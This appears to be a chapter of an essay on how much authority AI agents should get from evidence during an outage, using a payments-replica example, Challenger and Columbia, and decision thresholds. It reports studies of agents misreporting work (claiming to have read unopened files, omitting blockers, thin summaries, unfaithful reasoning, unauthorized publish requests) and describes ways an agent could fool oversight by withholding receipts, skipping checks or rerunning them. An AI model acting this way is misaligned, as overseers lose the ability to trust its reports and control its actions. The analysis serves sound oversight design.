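The total probability of silence, 1 − *h* + *ht*, equals *s*, so the share of silences that conceal something is 1 − *s*.

| Probability that R has evidence (*h*) | R withholds evidence below (*t*) | R is silent | Silences that conceal evidence |
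|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% of the time | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% of the time | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% of the time | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Never | – |

With *h* = 0.8, R can hide nearly a third of the possible results. This also hurts honest agents, because one with no evidence gets an estimate of 0.31 when 0.5 would be accurate.

Because of the square root, even a small doubt about whether R has evidence matters a good deal. If R has evidence 99% of the time, it can still withhold the worst 9% of results. To lower the cutoff to 0.01, the engineer would have to be about 99.99% sure that R has evidence.

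### A log of every check

A log kept by the runtime can remove that doubt. If the log lists the card processor comparison as completed, then *h* = 1 for that comparison, and the engineer can take R's silence about the result as a sign that it was bad. If the comparison isn't listed, the engineer knows that R has no result to hide, and no longer has to think worse of R because other agents conceal theirs.

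The log needs to list only the checks that ran, not their results, because R must then either show each result or let the engineer assume the worst. This could help when the results contain customer data that the engineer has no permission to see until R's request makes it necessary.

Such a log creates a new problem, however, because R can avoid a bad result by never running the comparison. Suppose R has noticed errors that put the chance of a safe switch at only 0.2, and the engineer doesn't know about them. Running the comparison would probably lower the engineer's estimate. If R skips it, the log will show that R has no result, and the estimate will stay at 0.5. An agent with this objective gains more from skipping the comparison as the log becomes more reliable.

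The company can remove this advantage by naming certain checks in advance and treating a missing one as a failure. Better still, the runtime could run all of them whenever an agent asks for authority, so that R doesn't choose which ones to run.

### One match out of three

How much the signed match should reassure the engineer depends on what else R ran and how it decides what to send. Suppose, as before, that the replica has a 70% chance of being intact and that each check passes 99% of intact replicas and 2% of damaged ones. Suppose also that the three checks' errors are independent.

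| What the engineer knows | Probability that the replica is intact |
|---|---|
| R ran one check, and it passed | 99.1% |
| R ran three checks and always sends one pass if it has any | 97.5% |
| R ran three checks; one passed and two failed | 1.2% |
| R ran three checks, and all passed | Over 99.99% |

The engineer may see the same signed report in all four cases. The second row assumes that R normally attaches only one result, even when all three pass. If R normally attaches every passing result, a single attached result means the other two failed, and the third row applies.

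R could also run one check many times and send only a successful run. If random errors make the check pass a damaged replica 2% of the time, independently on each run, R has about an even chance of getting at least one pass in 35 runs. The receipt from a successful run looks the same whether the check passed on the first attempt or the thirty-fifth, so the engineer needs the number of attempts as well as the result.

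### Choosing what to inspect

An engineer who knows about all the checks may still have time to look into only one. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a listener who must accept or reject a request that depends on two facts. The speaker knows both facts and can say anything about them, but the listener can verify only one. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule under which the listener makes the fewest mistakes.

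Suppose the switch is safe only if the replica has both the payments from before 02:00 and the payments since. R reports that both sets are complete, whether or not they are. The engineer inspects the older payments with probability *π* and the recent ones otherwise, and approves the switch if the inspected set is complete.

| State of the replica | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Both sets complete | 0 |
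| Only the older payments complete | *π* |
| Only the recent payments complete | 1 − *π* |

The mistakes add up to 1 whatever *π* is. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule can bring the total for such a trio below 1, even if it sometimes refuses a good request. When only one set is complete, R can still say whatever it would say if both were, and inspecting the complete set will give the same result. They call this bound the L-principle because the three cases form an L when plotted on a grid.

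The engineer can still choose which mistakes to risk by choosing which set to inspect. Suppose that in four-fifths of the replicas with one incomplete set, the incomplete set is the recent payments. Choosing a set by coin toss would let half of these replicas through, while always inspecting the recent payments would let through only a fifth. If R chose which set to verify, it could pick the complete one every time, and all of these replicas would get through.

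Letting the agent choose which item the engineer checks can work better when a strong result on one item makes up for a weak result on the other. Suppose R wants to divert traffic to two other sites, and the plan is sound if their spare capacities add up to at least 1. Each capacity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the engineer always measures the first site and approves at 1/2 or more, a quarter of the decisions will be wrong. If R picks the site and the engineer approves at 2/3 or more, only a sixth will be wrong, because the engineer can infer that the other site has no more capacity than the one R picked.

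The replica is different because a perfect match for 02:00 can't make up for payments lost at 02:09. The engineer should therefore decide what to inspect.

### What agents leave out of their reports

The theory assumes that an agent withholds evidence to get a better result. AI agents also leave evidence out for more ordinary reasons, such as keeping a summary short.

Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a study by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich of 5,851 real sessions in which agents wrote code for developers. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 each. The agents' closing summaries mentioned roughly one action in eleven, and readers could recover only about a fifth of the full record from them. A validation check in the study failed, so the researchers call the summaries thin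 but don't claim they are false.

A brief report isn't bad in itself, since few developers would want to read about all 61 actions. More troubling, the study also found that the summaries drifted back toward the original plan most strongly in the sessions where the agent had abandoned it, which are the sessions where a reader most needs to know what changed.

Agents also leave out facts that bear on the quality of their work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared their final reports with records of what they had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In roughly half of all runs, therefore,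 a user who trusted the report would have been wrong about how much the agent had reviewed.

In runs with these misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. The unopened files probably explain much of the difference. An honest report would not have revealed the defects, but it would have shown the user where to look. Agents that could delegate to helper agents covered more files but still produced misleading reports.

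Newer models are not always better in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, so telling a model what to report solves at least part of the problem.

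Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that similar test scores mean similar safety, because tests become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. The rate of omissions in ordinary work could therefore differ from the rate OpenAI measured.

A missing file could easily lead to the same omission in the replica example. Suppose R tries to compare the replica's log with an archived copy but can't find the archive. It then writes "I checked the replica's log and found no conflict with the archive," which is literally true but omits that R never made the comparison.

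Assuming the worst about everything an agent leaves out is too harsh when omissions are often innocent. If R mentions five of 61 actions, the other 56 are not all unfavorable. The company can make omissions more informative by giving R a form on which it must mark each required check as passed, failed or not run. R then can't leave an answer blank just to be brief, so the engineer has good reason to be suspicious of a blank.

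### Calls without receipts

Receipts expose some omissions automatically. NabaOS, Basu's receipt system, keeps one receipt for every tool call, so any receipt the report doesn't cite marks a call the agent left out. In the replica example, the runtime would hold three receipts and R's report would cite one.

Basu's benchmark tested six types of error, but omitted calls were not one of them, so its results don't show how well this works in practice. Finding the uncited receipts is easier than deciding which ones matter. In an average session from the coding study, a program that flagged every unmentioned call would raise about 55 flags. For R's request, it would make more sense to flag only calls that failed or examined the replica.

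If an answer lacks the tags that link its claims to receipts, NabaOS treats the whole answer as having no evidence, which is its worst case. Depending on the model, 8% to 15% of answers lacked tags. The rule is cautious, but in an outage it would mean setting aside some good reports because of their format.

NabaOS also cannot make receipts for the intermediate steps of an outside agent that runs its own tools. It can recheck the web addresses and calculations that the agent reports, but this doesn't reveal a failed check the agent never mentioned.

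A call that the agent never made is even harder to detect, because no system can sign a receipt for it. For example, the card processor signs nothing if R never asks it for its figures. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and lists it among the limits of Sello, in which receipts are signed by the services that the agent calls.

Figuera also distinguishes between verifying a receipt and finding all of an agent's receipts. Sello's public log can prove that a particular receipt is in the log and that nobody has altered it. Whether a search returns every receipt that belongs to an agent depends on how the search works, so the engineer could verify every receipt in the results and still be missing one.

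If receipts are numbered consecutively and R passes on 1, 2 and 4, the engineer can see that one is missing. But if R made four calls and passes on only the first three receipts, the sequence looks complete, so the engineer should get the latest number directly from the runtime. Even then, the numbers cover only the calls that R made.

### The coverage ratio

To notice that R never made a call, the engineer needs to know which calls to expect. Brömme proposes a simple measure of this:

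*C* = *M*/*N*.

*N* is the number of events that should have left a record, and *M* is the number of those events that have at least one valid record. Several records of the same event count only once. If *C* is below 1, at least one event has no valid record.

*N* has to come from a source other than the records, such as a written policy, a workflow specification, or a rule in the gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through. If the engineer used the records to work out what to expect, a missing record would be left out of both *N* and *M*, and *C* would stay at 1.

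Suppose the company's runbook requires four records before anyone switches payments to a replica. R's three checks supply three of them, but R never took the fourth, a reading that shows the old primary is off.

| Records that the engineer counts | *N* taken from the records | *N* taken from the runbook |
|---|---|---|
| Those R sent | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| All receipts held by the runtime | 3/3 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |

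In the last column, the two results that R withheld account for the difference between 25% and 75%, and the reading it never took accounts for the remaining 25%. The first column shows full coverage in both rows.

A failed check with a valid record counts toward *M* as much as a successful one. *C* therefore measures how much the engineer can see, and a high value is not a reason to approve the switch. Even *C* = 1 doesn't prove that the records are complete, because the list of expected events may leave something out, or R may have acted through a channel that nobody monitors. Brömme suggests sequence counters, gateway logs and independent observers to raise confidence, but none can prove that nothing happened outside the system.

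Whoever controls the list of expected events can also improve the ratio by removing events from it. Brömme therefore wants the list to carry a version number and to come from someone independent. Someone who controlled which records to preserve could likewise send only the harmless ones to an outside log, and every record there would pass verification. In Brömme's design, the program that classifies records as relevant or irrelevant has to sign its classifications and give reasons for them, so that others can review the records it set aside.

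If such a list was written for familiar faults, it may omit the one check that would reveal a new fault. The company can reduce this problem by attaching the list to the action instead of the fault. Nobody can predict every way a primary might fail, but whatever the cause, switching to a replica is safe only if the replica has the payments and the old primary has stopped. EvidenceNet's completion contract is similarly attached to an action, since it fixes in advance the observations needed to show that a network change worked.

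With the runbook's list and the runtime's receipts, the engineer can see that R's match at 02:00 came with a gap in the log, a shortfall of 31 payments and no reading from the old primary. The engineer should refuse the switch for now and have someone check whether the missing payments are still on the primary's disk.

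## Sound judgment that cannot be documented in time

Suppose R had supplied all four records the runbook requires, and each one supported the switch. A second agent, V, then tells the engineer that something about the replica looks wrong, but V cannot say what and has no record to show. If only documented knowledge counts, the engineer should ignore V and approve the switch, even if V is right.

The most serious objection to basing authority on evidence is that people and agents can know something before they can prove it, and an incident leaves little time to find the proof. NASA lost two space shuttles after engineers raised concerns they could not prove.

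### Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that unusually cold weather was forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between the booster's segments would move too slowly in the cold to hold back the hot gas. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (Michigan Public, 2026).

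The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that evening's teleconference between Thiokol and NASA. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the O-rings had been at 53°F on the coldest earlier flight. Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from that earlier flight and found that gas had blown past the first O-ring, leaving jet-black grease along a wide arc of the joint. A flight at 75°F had also left soot, but less. When NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify the concern, he could not, though he had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October. He could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

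Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed their reasoning. Another NASA official said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour. A senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers came back, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and its crew of seven died.

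Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening the company was trying to show that they would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The engineers knew of a serious risk, but NASA was asking them to prove that failure was certain. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. A proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

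They could have made a much better case from records they already had. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. O-rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

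(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) = 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. This does not give the probability of losing a shuttle, and 26°F was far colder than any of these flights. But it would have answered the objection that a warm flight had also left soot. So Challenger is only partly a case of judgment that nobody could document in time. The engineers could not have measured the rubber's resilience overnight, but someone could have made a table of 24 flights.

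The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argues that years of flights with damaged seals had led everyone involved to treat the damage as normal, and that they applied their usual standard that evening, which called for quantitative arguments, to a question on which they had few numbers. She rejects the common story that NASA's managers knowingly overrode the engineers. Both explanations can be partly right. Customer pressure may explain why the burden of proof moved, and habit may explain why people failed to notice. Lund said he realized only days later that the roles had switched.

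A signed document also helped hide the disagreement. William Lucas, who directed the NASA center responsible for the boosters, heard before the teleconference that some people at Thiokol were worried about the cold. Early the next morning he learned that some of them had at first recommended against launching but that the issue had been resolved. He did not pass this on, because he had seen a fax recommending launch, signed by a Thiokol vice president. The fax was genuine and gave the company's final position, but it left Lucas unaware that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. He testified that knowing this would have changed his view. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, had not heard about the objections.

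### Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's liftoff on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. They estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which NASA had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while this piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches.

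The Crater program predicted a hole deeper than the wing's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and ignored the tiles' stronger lower layer. They also had little confidence in their own estimate. Rodney Rocha, who led the NASA side of the team, wrote that without better pictures the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

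NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She ended the effort without asking the engineers who were studying the strike. NASA had asked the military to prepare, but withdrew the request within 90 minutes.

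A manager told the engineers that they could have pictures only if they showed a "mandatory need", which nobody defined. They needed the pictures to show that the wing might be badly damaged. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. The team then decided not to ask for pictures in its presentation to managers. Columbia broke up during its return on February 1, and its crew of seven died.

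| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineers knew | The coldest earlier flight had the worst soot, and this one would be much colder | The foam was far larger than anything in Crater's tests |
| What they could show | Photographs and charts of past damage, but no measurements that settled the effect of cold | A damage estimate with large uncertainties |
| What could have strengthened their case | A table of all 24 flights by temperature | Pictures of the wing |
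| What NASA expected them to prove | That the seals would fail | That they needed the pictures |

NASA managers accepted without proof Calvin Schomburg's assurance that any damage would be a matter for routine maintenance. They regarded him as an expert on the shuttle's heat protection, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, which the foam may have hit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concludes that managers should have given more room to qualitative and intuitive judgments when lives were at risk. But Schomburg's view was also an expert's judgment, so a rule that favored intuition would have supported his claim as much as Rocha's. It would have been safer to apply the same standard to reassuring claims as to alarming ones.

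Neither investigation shows how often unproved warnings are correct, because investigators study the warnings that came before a disaster, and nobody writes a comparable report about an engineer whose fears proved unfounded. The two cases do show that a demand for proof can suppress a correct warning, and that the people giving the warning may give up before anyone formally refuses them.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

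Boisjoly and Rocha could explain their concerns but could not prove them, and some experts cannot even explain theirs. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they usually recognized a situation as a familiar type and took the first course of action that seemed workable. They seldom compared options.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire that did not respond as expected. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterward, the floor collapsed. The main fire had been burning in a basement he did not know about. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein questioned him and found more ordinary clues: the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and the fire was too quiet because the floor muffled it.

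If a superior had demanded evidence before letting the crew leave, the lieutenant would have had none to offer. The evidence existed, but it took a long interview after the event to find it. Stories like this one have the same bias as accident reports, since people remember the hunches that saved them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more skeptical of intuition, agreed that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had a good chance to learn from it, and that the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

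The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen accepts in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but argues that demanding explanations can also damage expertise. Experts often act on reasons that only someone with their training can appreciate. If they must justify each action to outsiders, they can act on their real reasons and invent others for the audience. Or they can limit themselves to actions that outsiders will understand, and stop using much of what they know.

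According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, some engineers on the teleconference before the Challenger launch had important information but did not speak, partly because they assumed that others had better data. An evidence rule could similarly keep AI agents from reporting important information. If an agent needs a signed tool receipt for every claim, it may concentrate on faults that leave good records and neglect warning signs that no tool can attest to, such as a customer's complaint that a payment has vanished.

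### Hunches from a language model

Like the lieutenant, V cannot explain its warning. But the lieutenant had seen many fires and how they ended, while V may never have learned whether its earlier warnings were correct. V could still have picked up a useful pattern from its training data, but the engineer cannot tell whether it did from how sure V sounds.

Asking V for its reasons may not help much, because a model's explanation can leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint led a model to change its answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better or worse. Such omissions are a version of Nguyen's invented reasons, but they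 require no intent to deceive.

A stated reason is still useful if it points to something the engineer can check. Suppose V says that the replica's log has too few entries after 02:05. The engineer can count them, and a low count is evidence about the replica whether or not it prompted the warning. A normal count disproves the stated reason but not the warning, since V may have reacted to something else.

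The company can also investigate V in ways that would be impossible with a person. It can remove part of V's input and run V again. If the warning disappears only when the log lines around 02:09 are missing, the engineer knows to examine those lines. V's output may vary between runs, so the company needs to run each version of the input several times, but it can do these runs in parallel.

Nguyen's worry about narrowing also applies to agents, through their instructions and training. A company that rewards agents only for documented claims may end up with agents that don't mention anything else. It can reduce this risk by giving agents a place to report a concern without evidence. Such a concern fits the "unproven" category in Ghosh's protocol, which rates claims as proven, unproven or failed. It should stay visible without counting as a fact.

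### Warnings and requests for control

V needs less evidence than R because V is asking for the engineer's attention, while R is asking for control. If the engineer looks into V's warning and finds nothing, the company loses a few minutes, but if the engineer grants R's request and R is wrong, the mistake is much harder to undo.

An unproved warning can justify a check rather than a decision. Rocha's team wanted someone to look at the wing. Their analysis had not shown that the shuttle was in danger, and they were not asking to end the mission or take control of it. Managers objected that the maneuver would interrupt experiments and that nothing could be done about any damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board disputes the second point and describes a rescue and repair that might have saved the crew. Even a small chance of a rescue would have justified interrupting the experiments.

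The Challenger engineers asked NASA to postpone the launch. Mulloy complained that a 53°F limit might prevent launches until April. The engineers had little data, and it may have been too weak to justify such a disruptive permanent rule, but it was good enough to justify delaying one launch while someone assembled the flight history.

When checks are slow, the ability to issue warnings gives some control over the incident, because anyone who can trigger a check can prolong the outage. If ten agents each issue a groundless warning in 5% of incidents, independently of one another, the engineer will receive at least one in about 40% of incidents (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An attacker could keep the payments system down just by repeatedly raising doubts. The company could limit how many checks each agent can trigger, and lower the limit for agents that often raise false alarms, but such a limit will eventually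 block a correct warning.

A warning also has to reach the person who decides. Lucas saw the signed recommendation but not the engineers' objections. The company could require every request for authority to include any open objections, in the objectors' own words and with their signatures. The record would need to show only that someone made the objection, not that it is right. The engineer would then see V's warning beside R's four favorable records, and R could not summarize it as a resolved concern.

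### A track record as evidence

V cannot document what is wrong with the replica, but the company may be able to document how reliable V's warnings are. Suppose the company has run V on 200 past switches with known outcomes. V warned about 14 of the 20 replicas that turned out to be damaged (70%) and 9 of the 180 that were intact (5%), so its warning is informative even without an explanation.

The table applies these rates to the replica. As before, the replica starts with a 70% chance of being intact, and each check passes 99% of intact replicas and 2% of damaged ones. V's mistakes and those of the checks are independent.

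| What the engineer has | Probability that the replica is damaged |
|---|---|
| A checksum match | 0.9% |
| The match and V's warning | 11% |
| The match, the warning and a second check that passes | 0.2% |
| The match, the warning and a second check that fails | 92% |

V is probably wrong, since the replica is still 89% likely to be intact after the warning. But the risk is about twelve times what it was, which is a good reason to run a second check. If that check passes, the engineer can be more confident that the replica is intact than before the warning.

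The record has to include every warning, or V's operator could show only the successful ones. V should sign each warning when issuing it, and the runtime should log it before anyone knows the outcome. The record also has to count the times V did not warn. Otherwise an agent that warned about every replica would appear to have predicted every failure.

Even an accurate record can mislead. Serious incidents are rare, so the record may contain only a few. If V has seen only two damaged replicas and warned about both, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 22%, since an agent with that rate would still get both right about 5% of the time. A new version of the model may also behave differently from the one that produced the record. And if the engineer cancels a switch because of V's warning, nobody learns whether the replica was damaged unless someone examines it afterward.

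A record of success can also come from conditions that no longer hold. Mulloy noted that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. But a shuttle with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights about 5% of the time, and none of those flights had been nearly as cold. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn does not make the next any safer. V's record on ordinary replica failures may likewise be weak evidence about how it would handle a kind of failure it has never encountered.

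### When the check takes too long

Columbia was in orbit for 16 days, which left time to ask for pictures. The Challenger engineers had one evening, which was enough time to make the table of flights but not to run new tests on the rubber. The lieutenant in the burning house had no time to check anything, but he did not need permission, and the crew could have gone back in if he had been wrong.

It makes sense to let an unproved warning trigger a step that is protective and easy to reverse, much as any sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can halt flight operations. In the replica example, V's warning could delay the switch for three minutes while the engineer compares the card processor's totals. Meanwhile, the company could accept orders and charge customers later, so that the delay does less harm.

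Some systems have no harmless way to wait. Columbia could not stay in orbit indefinitely, and a hospital that loses its medication records may endanger patients both by waiting and by switching to a damaged copy. If the only useful check of V's warning takes an hour and the hospital has ten minutes, the decider has to choose without knowing whether the warning is right. The decider can use V's track record to judge how much weight to give the warning, but if V has no record on similar failures, the decider has little evidence beyond V's word.

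## How much authority the evidence can justify

The engineer may have good evidence that the replica is intact and still not know whether to let R switch payments to it. That decision also depends on who may order a switch and how sure that person must be. A checksum report cannot establish either, so the company needs a rule for what a given body of evidence permits.

### Evidence, policy and permission

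Complete evidence can be a reason to refuse. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an engineering simulation supplied every required record, but the records showed that the design failed. Even favorable evidence only makes a claim more likely, so several recent system designs keep evidence, policy and permission separate.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a system from ChainIT, a digital identity and payments company. One record lists who in an organization may do what, within which limits and for how long. Other records each hold one fact, such as the result of a sanctions check. A program checks these facts against the organization's policy. If everything passes, the system issues a credential that allows one exact payment, works only once and expires within minutes.

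In their example, a finance director named Jane may approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver for those above $25,000. She allows a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without asking anyone. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs approval from Jane and the second approver, however good the agent's evidence about the vendor is. Their approval covers only that payment, and the agent's limit stays at $5,000 per payment.

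Permission is not enough without acceptable evidence either. If a vendor's name may match one on a sanctions list, the system holds the payment until someone resolves the match, even though Jane's authority is unchanged. The paper reports no tests of the design. It acknowledges that an authorized person may be deceived about an invoice and that an authoritative source may supply wrong data.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) applies a similar separation to other actions by company agents. Its program scores each piece of evidence on features such as its source and signature, but a high score does not authorize anything. A rule lists the types of evidence an action requires, so ten weak documents cannot replace one missing approval. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. If evidence is missing or the action is unfamiliar, the program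 sends the request to a person.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, the program never allowed an action it should have stopped. On another 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, it was more cautious than two human reviewers, and a language model agreed with the reviewers more often than the program did.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues show that removing required evidence can never turn a refusal into permission. An agent could still withhold a record that contradicts a required one, so the rule should also name the checks most likely to reveal a problem.

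*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, 2026) proposes a standard for the last step, granting permission to carry out one specific proposed action. Wu states that meeting the standard does not establish that the evidence is true.

### What records of authority add

In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell which version of a piece of work is authorized. In one task, a logging program had two versions of a privacy setting. The first hid login credentials, and the second also hid cookies. The publishing system had accepted the second version in some cases and rejected it in others. The agent should have adopted the second version only if the system had accepted it, but the files alone did not show whether it had.

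Agents that saw both versions but no publishing records resolved none of 32 cases. With the records they resolved all 32, whether they saw the raw records or the same facts in a structured format.

The zero reflects 32 failures, but the agents made no unsafe changes. In the logging task they declined to decide, which counted as a failure even if the right version was already in place. The records therefore helped the agents finish the work, but this experiment gives no evidence that the records made them safer.

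A second experiment gives a reason not to rely on the agents for safety. It included cases where the agent had no permission to publish. With raw records, DeepSeek V4 Flash requested publication in all eight of these cases. With structured records it requested publication in none, but in seven of the eight it gave no usable decision. GPT-5.4 Nano made one unauthorized request with raw records and six with structured records.

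Li and colleagues then took the 32 decisions that the models had made with structured records and ran them through a separate program, which checked current permissions before publishing anything. It blocked all six unauthorized requests and carried out all 12 valid ones. In four other cases the agent had permission but had not made a valid request, a problem that checking permissions cannot fix. The program also depends on accurate permission records. Other designs can work too, since three competing systems passed the same tests once the researchers added the missing checks.

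### A threshold for acting

A rule also has to settle how strong the evidence must be. Let *G* be what the company gains, compared with waiting, if R switches payments to an intact replica. Let *L* be what it loses, compared with waiting, if the replica is damaged. If *p* is the probability that the replica is intact, switching is better than waiting on average when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

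Medicine uses the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace this approach to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

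Suppose restoring payments a few minutes sooner is worth 5 units, and double charges and lost payments would do 100 units of harm. The threshold is then 100/105, or 0.952. The table applies this threshold to the probabilities calculated earlier.

| Evidence | Probability that the replica is intact | Above 0.952? |
|---|---|---|
| R's word | 0.847 | No |
| One match from a source with a 10% risk of being broken or compromised | 0.951 | No, but only just |
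| Two matches from that source | 0.958 | Yes, but only just |
| One match from a sound source | 0.991 | Yes |

The two middle rows fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Switching would lose about 0.1 units on average in the first and gain about 0.6 in the second. No company knows its risks precisely enough to rely on so small a difference, so the engineer would do better to find a separate source than to argue over the exact figures.

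The threshold is much lower for a protective step that is easy to reverse. Suppose that, on another night, agent V warns without evidence that something is corrupting the customer database. The engineer can make the database read-only, so people can look things up but not change them. If this gains 10 units when V is right and loses 1 when V is wrong, the engineer should act when more than 1 in 11 such warnings (about 0.09) is correct.

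#### Who supplies the numbers

R should not set the threshold, because it could get authority more easily by understating *L*. Even an agent with no such motive may use a poor threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval. Each model made predictions, was told how accurate they were likely to be, and chose whether to act on each one or escalate the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated about half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated about half at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

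The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, and their estimates were too high in 66% of 304 comparisons. Training helped a good deal. One small model then followed the stated costs almost perfectly, but its score dropped from 100% to about 84% when it wasn't given the accuracy figure. So an agent can learn to apply a company's threshold, but it still needs a reliable probability from another source. These were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may estimate their accuracy better.

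The person who receives the decision can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes this in a formula for when an agent should escalate. At the agent's last step, it should ask when its own probability of being right is below

*q* − *γ*/*L*,

where *q* is the probability that the person gets it right, *γ* is the cost of asking, and *L* is the loss from an error. If asking costs 2 units, an error costs 100, and the engineer is right 98% of the time, R should ask whenever it is less than 96% sure. If a tired engineer is right only 90% of the time, the figure drops to 88%. This formula concerns when R should ask. It does not give R permission to act above that figure.

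#### When the evidence changes the loss

The threshold formula treats the probability of damage and the cost of damage as separate. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show that this fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent. The calculation then counts the outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. A company could make the same mistake by defining a "damaged" replica as one that would cause serious losses.

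Djulbegovic and colleagues also allow for people who weigh benefits and harms differently. Customers might consider a double charge worse than the company does, which would raise *L* and the threshold.

### What a check is worth

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this idea, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. It values an answer by how much the answer is expected to improve the final action.

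Suppose the engineer has only R's word, so the probability that the replica is intact is 0.847. The average results are:

- Switch at once: 0.847 × 5 − 0.153 × 100, a loss of about 11 units.
- Wait without checking: 0.
- Run the checksum and switch only if it matches: 0.847 × 0.99 × 5 − 0.153 × 0.02 × 100, a gain of about 3.9 units.

The checksum is therefore worth running if the delay causes a loss of less than 3.9 units. Even a perfect check would be worth only 4.2, so looking for a better one would gain the company very little.

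Böttcher and Felder give formulas for the range of probabilities in which a test is worth its cost. For the replica they give these limits:

| Cost of the delay | Refuse without checking below | Switch without checking above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.969 |

If the delay does no harm, the engineer should almost always check. The exception is a replica so doubtful that it would still be too risky after a match. As the delay becomes more harmful, the range in which checking makes sense narrows from both ends.

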